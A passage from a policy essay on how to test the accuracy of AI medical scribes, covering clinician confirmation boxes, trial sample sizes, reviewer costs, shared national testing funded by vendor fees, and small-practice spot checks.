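However, the audit cites no evidence that such a confirmation improves checking, and there are reasons to doubt it. Clinicians already confirm their notes in much the same way, by signing them. A doctor can tick a box without reading anything, and probably will if it appears 20 times a day. The ticked box would then mainly strengthen the case against the doctor if a patient was harmed.

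A hospital could test whether the box helps clinicians catch errors by randomly assigning them to sign with or without it and comparing their catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, it would need about 170 errors in each group. If it counted only serious errors, it would need roughly 3,200 notes per group to find that many. It could also test a more demanding version that asks the clinician to enter the main diagnosis and any new drugs before the draft appears. That would take longer, but nobody could complete it without thinking about the consultation.

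### Who would pay

Reviewers' time is likely to be the largest cost. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians took 11.4 minutes to check a summary against its source. At that speed, two reviewers each checking the same 456 notes from one scribe would need about 173 hours in total. A practice with three doctors couldn't do this, and it would make little sense for hundreds of practices to repeat the same test.

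A regional or national body could run the test once for everyone. Testing all 30 suppliers on England's registry would take about 5,200 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three clinicians. That is a modest amount of work for a health service that wants scribes in every setting. The body would need a permanent budget, because it would have to repeat at least part of the test as the products changed.

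Vendors could pay for the testing through a registration fee, but the public body should choose the testers so vendors can't shop around for a lenient one. Vendors would probably pass the fee on in their prices, which seems fair, since the buyers benefit. A flat fee, however, would be harder on small companies than on large ones such as Microsoft.

NHS England plans an AVT Centre of Excellence with hospital trusts that have already used scribes successfully, and has promised guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027. The letter announcing the centre describes help with implementation, contracts and measuring benefits, but no common accuracy test. The Veterans Health Administration ran a comparison but did not name the vendors. A shared test would help small practices only if its results identified each product by name.

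Shared testing can't cover every practice's conditions, which may include its own template, noisy rooms or many patients who use an interpreter. A small practice could choose a scribe from the shared results and then check 20 of its own notes against recordings, which would take about four hours. Twenty notes are far too few to measure how often a rare error occurs, but they have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 14% of notes, such as a template that often drops the diagnosis.
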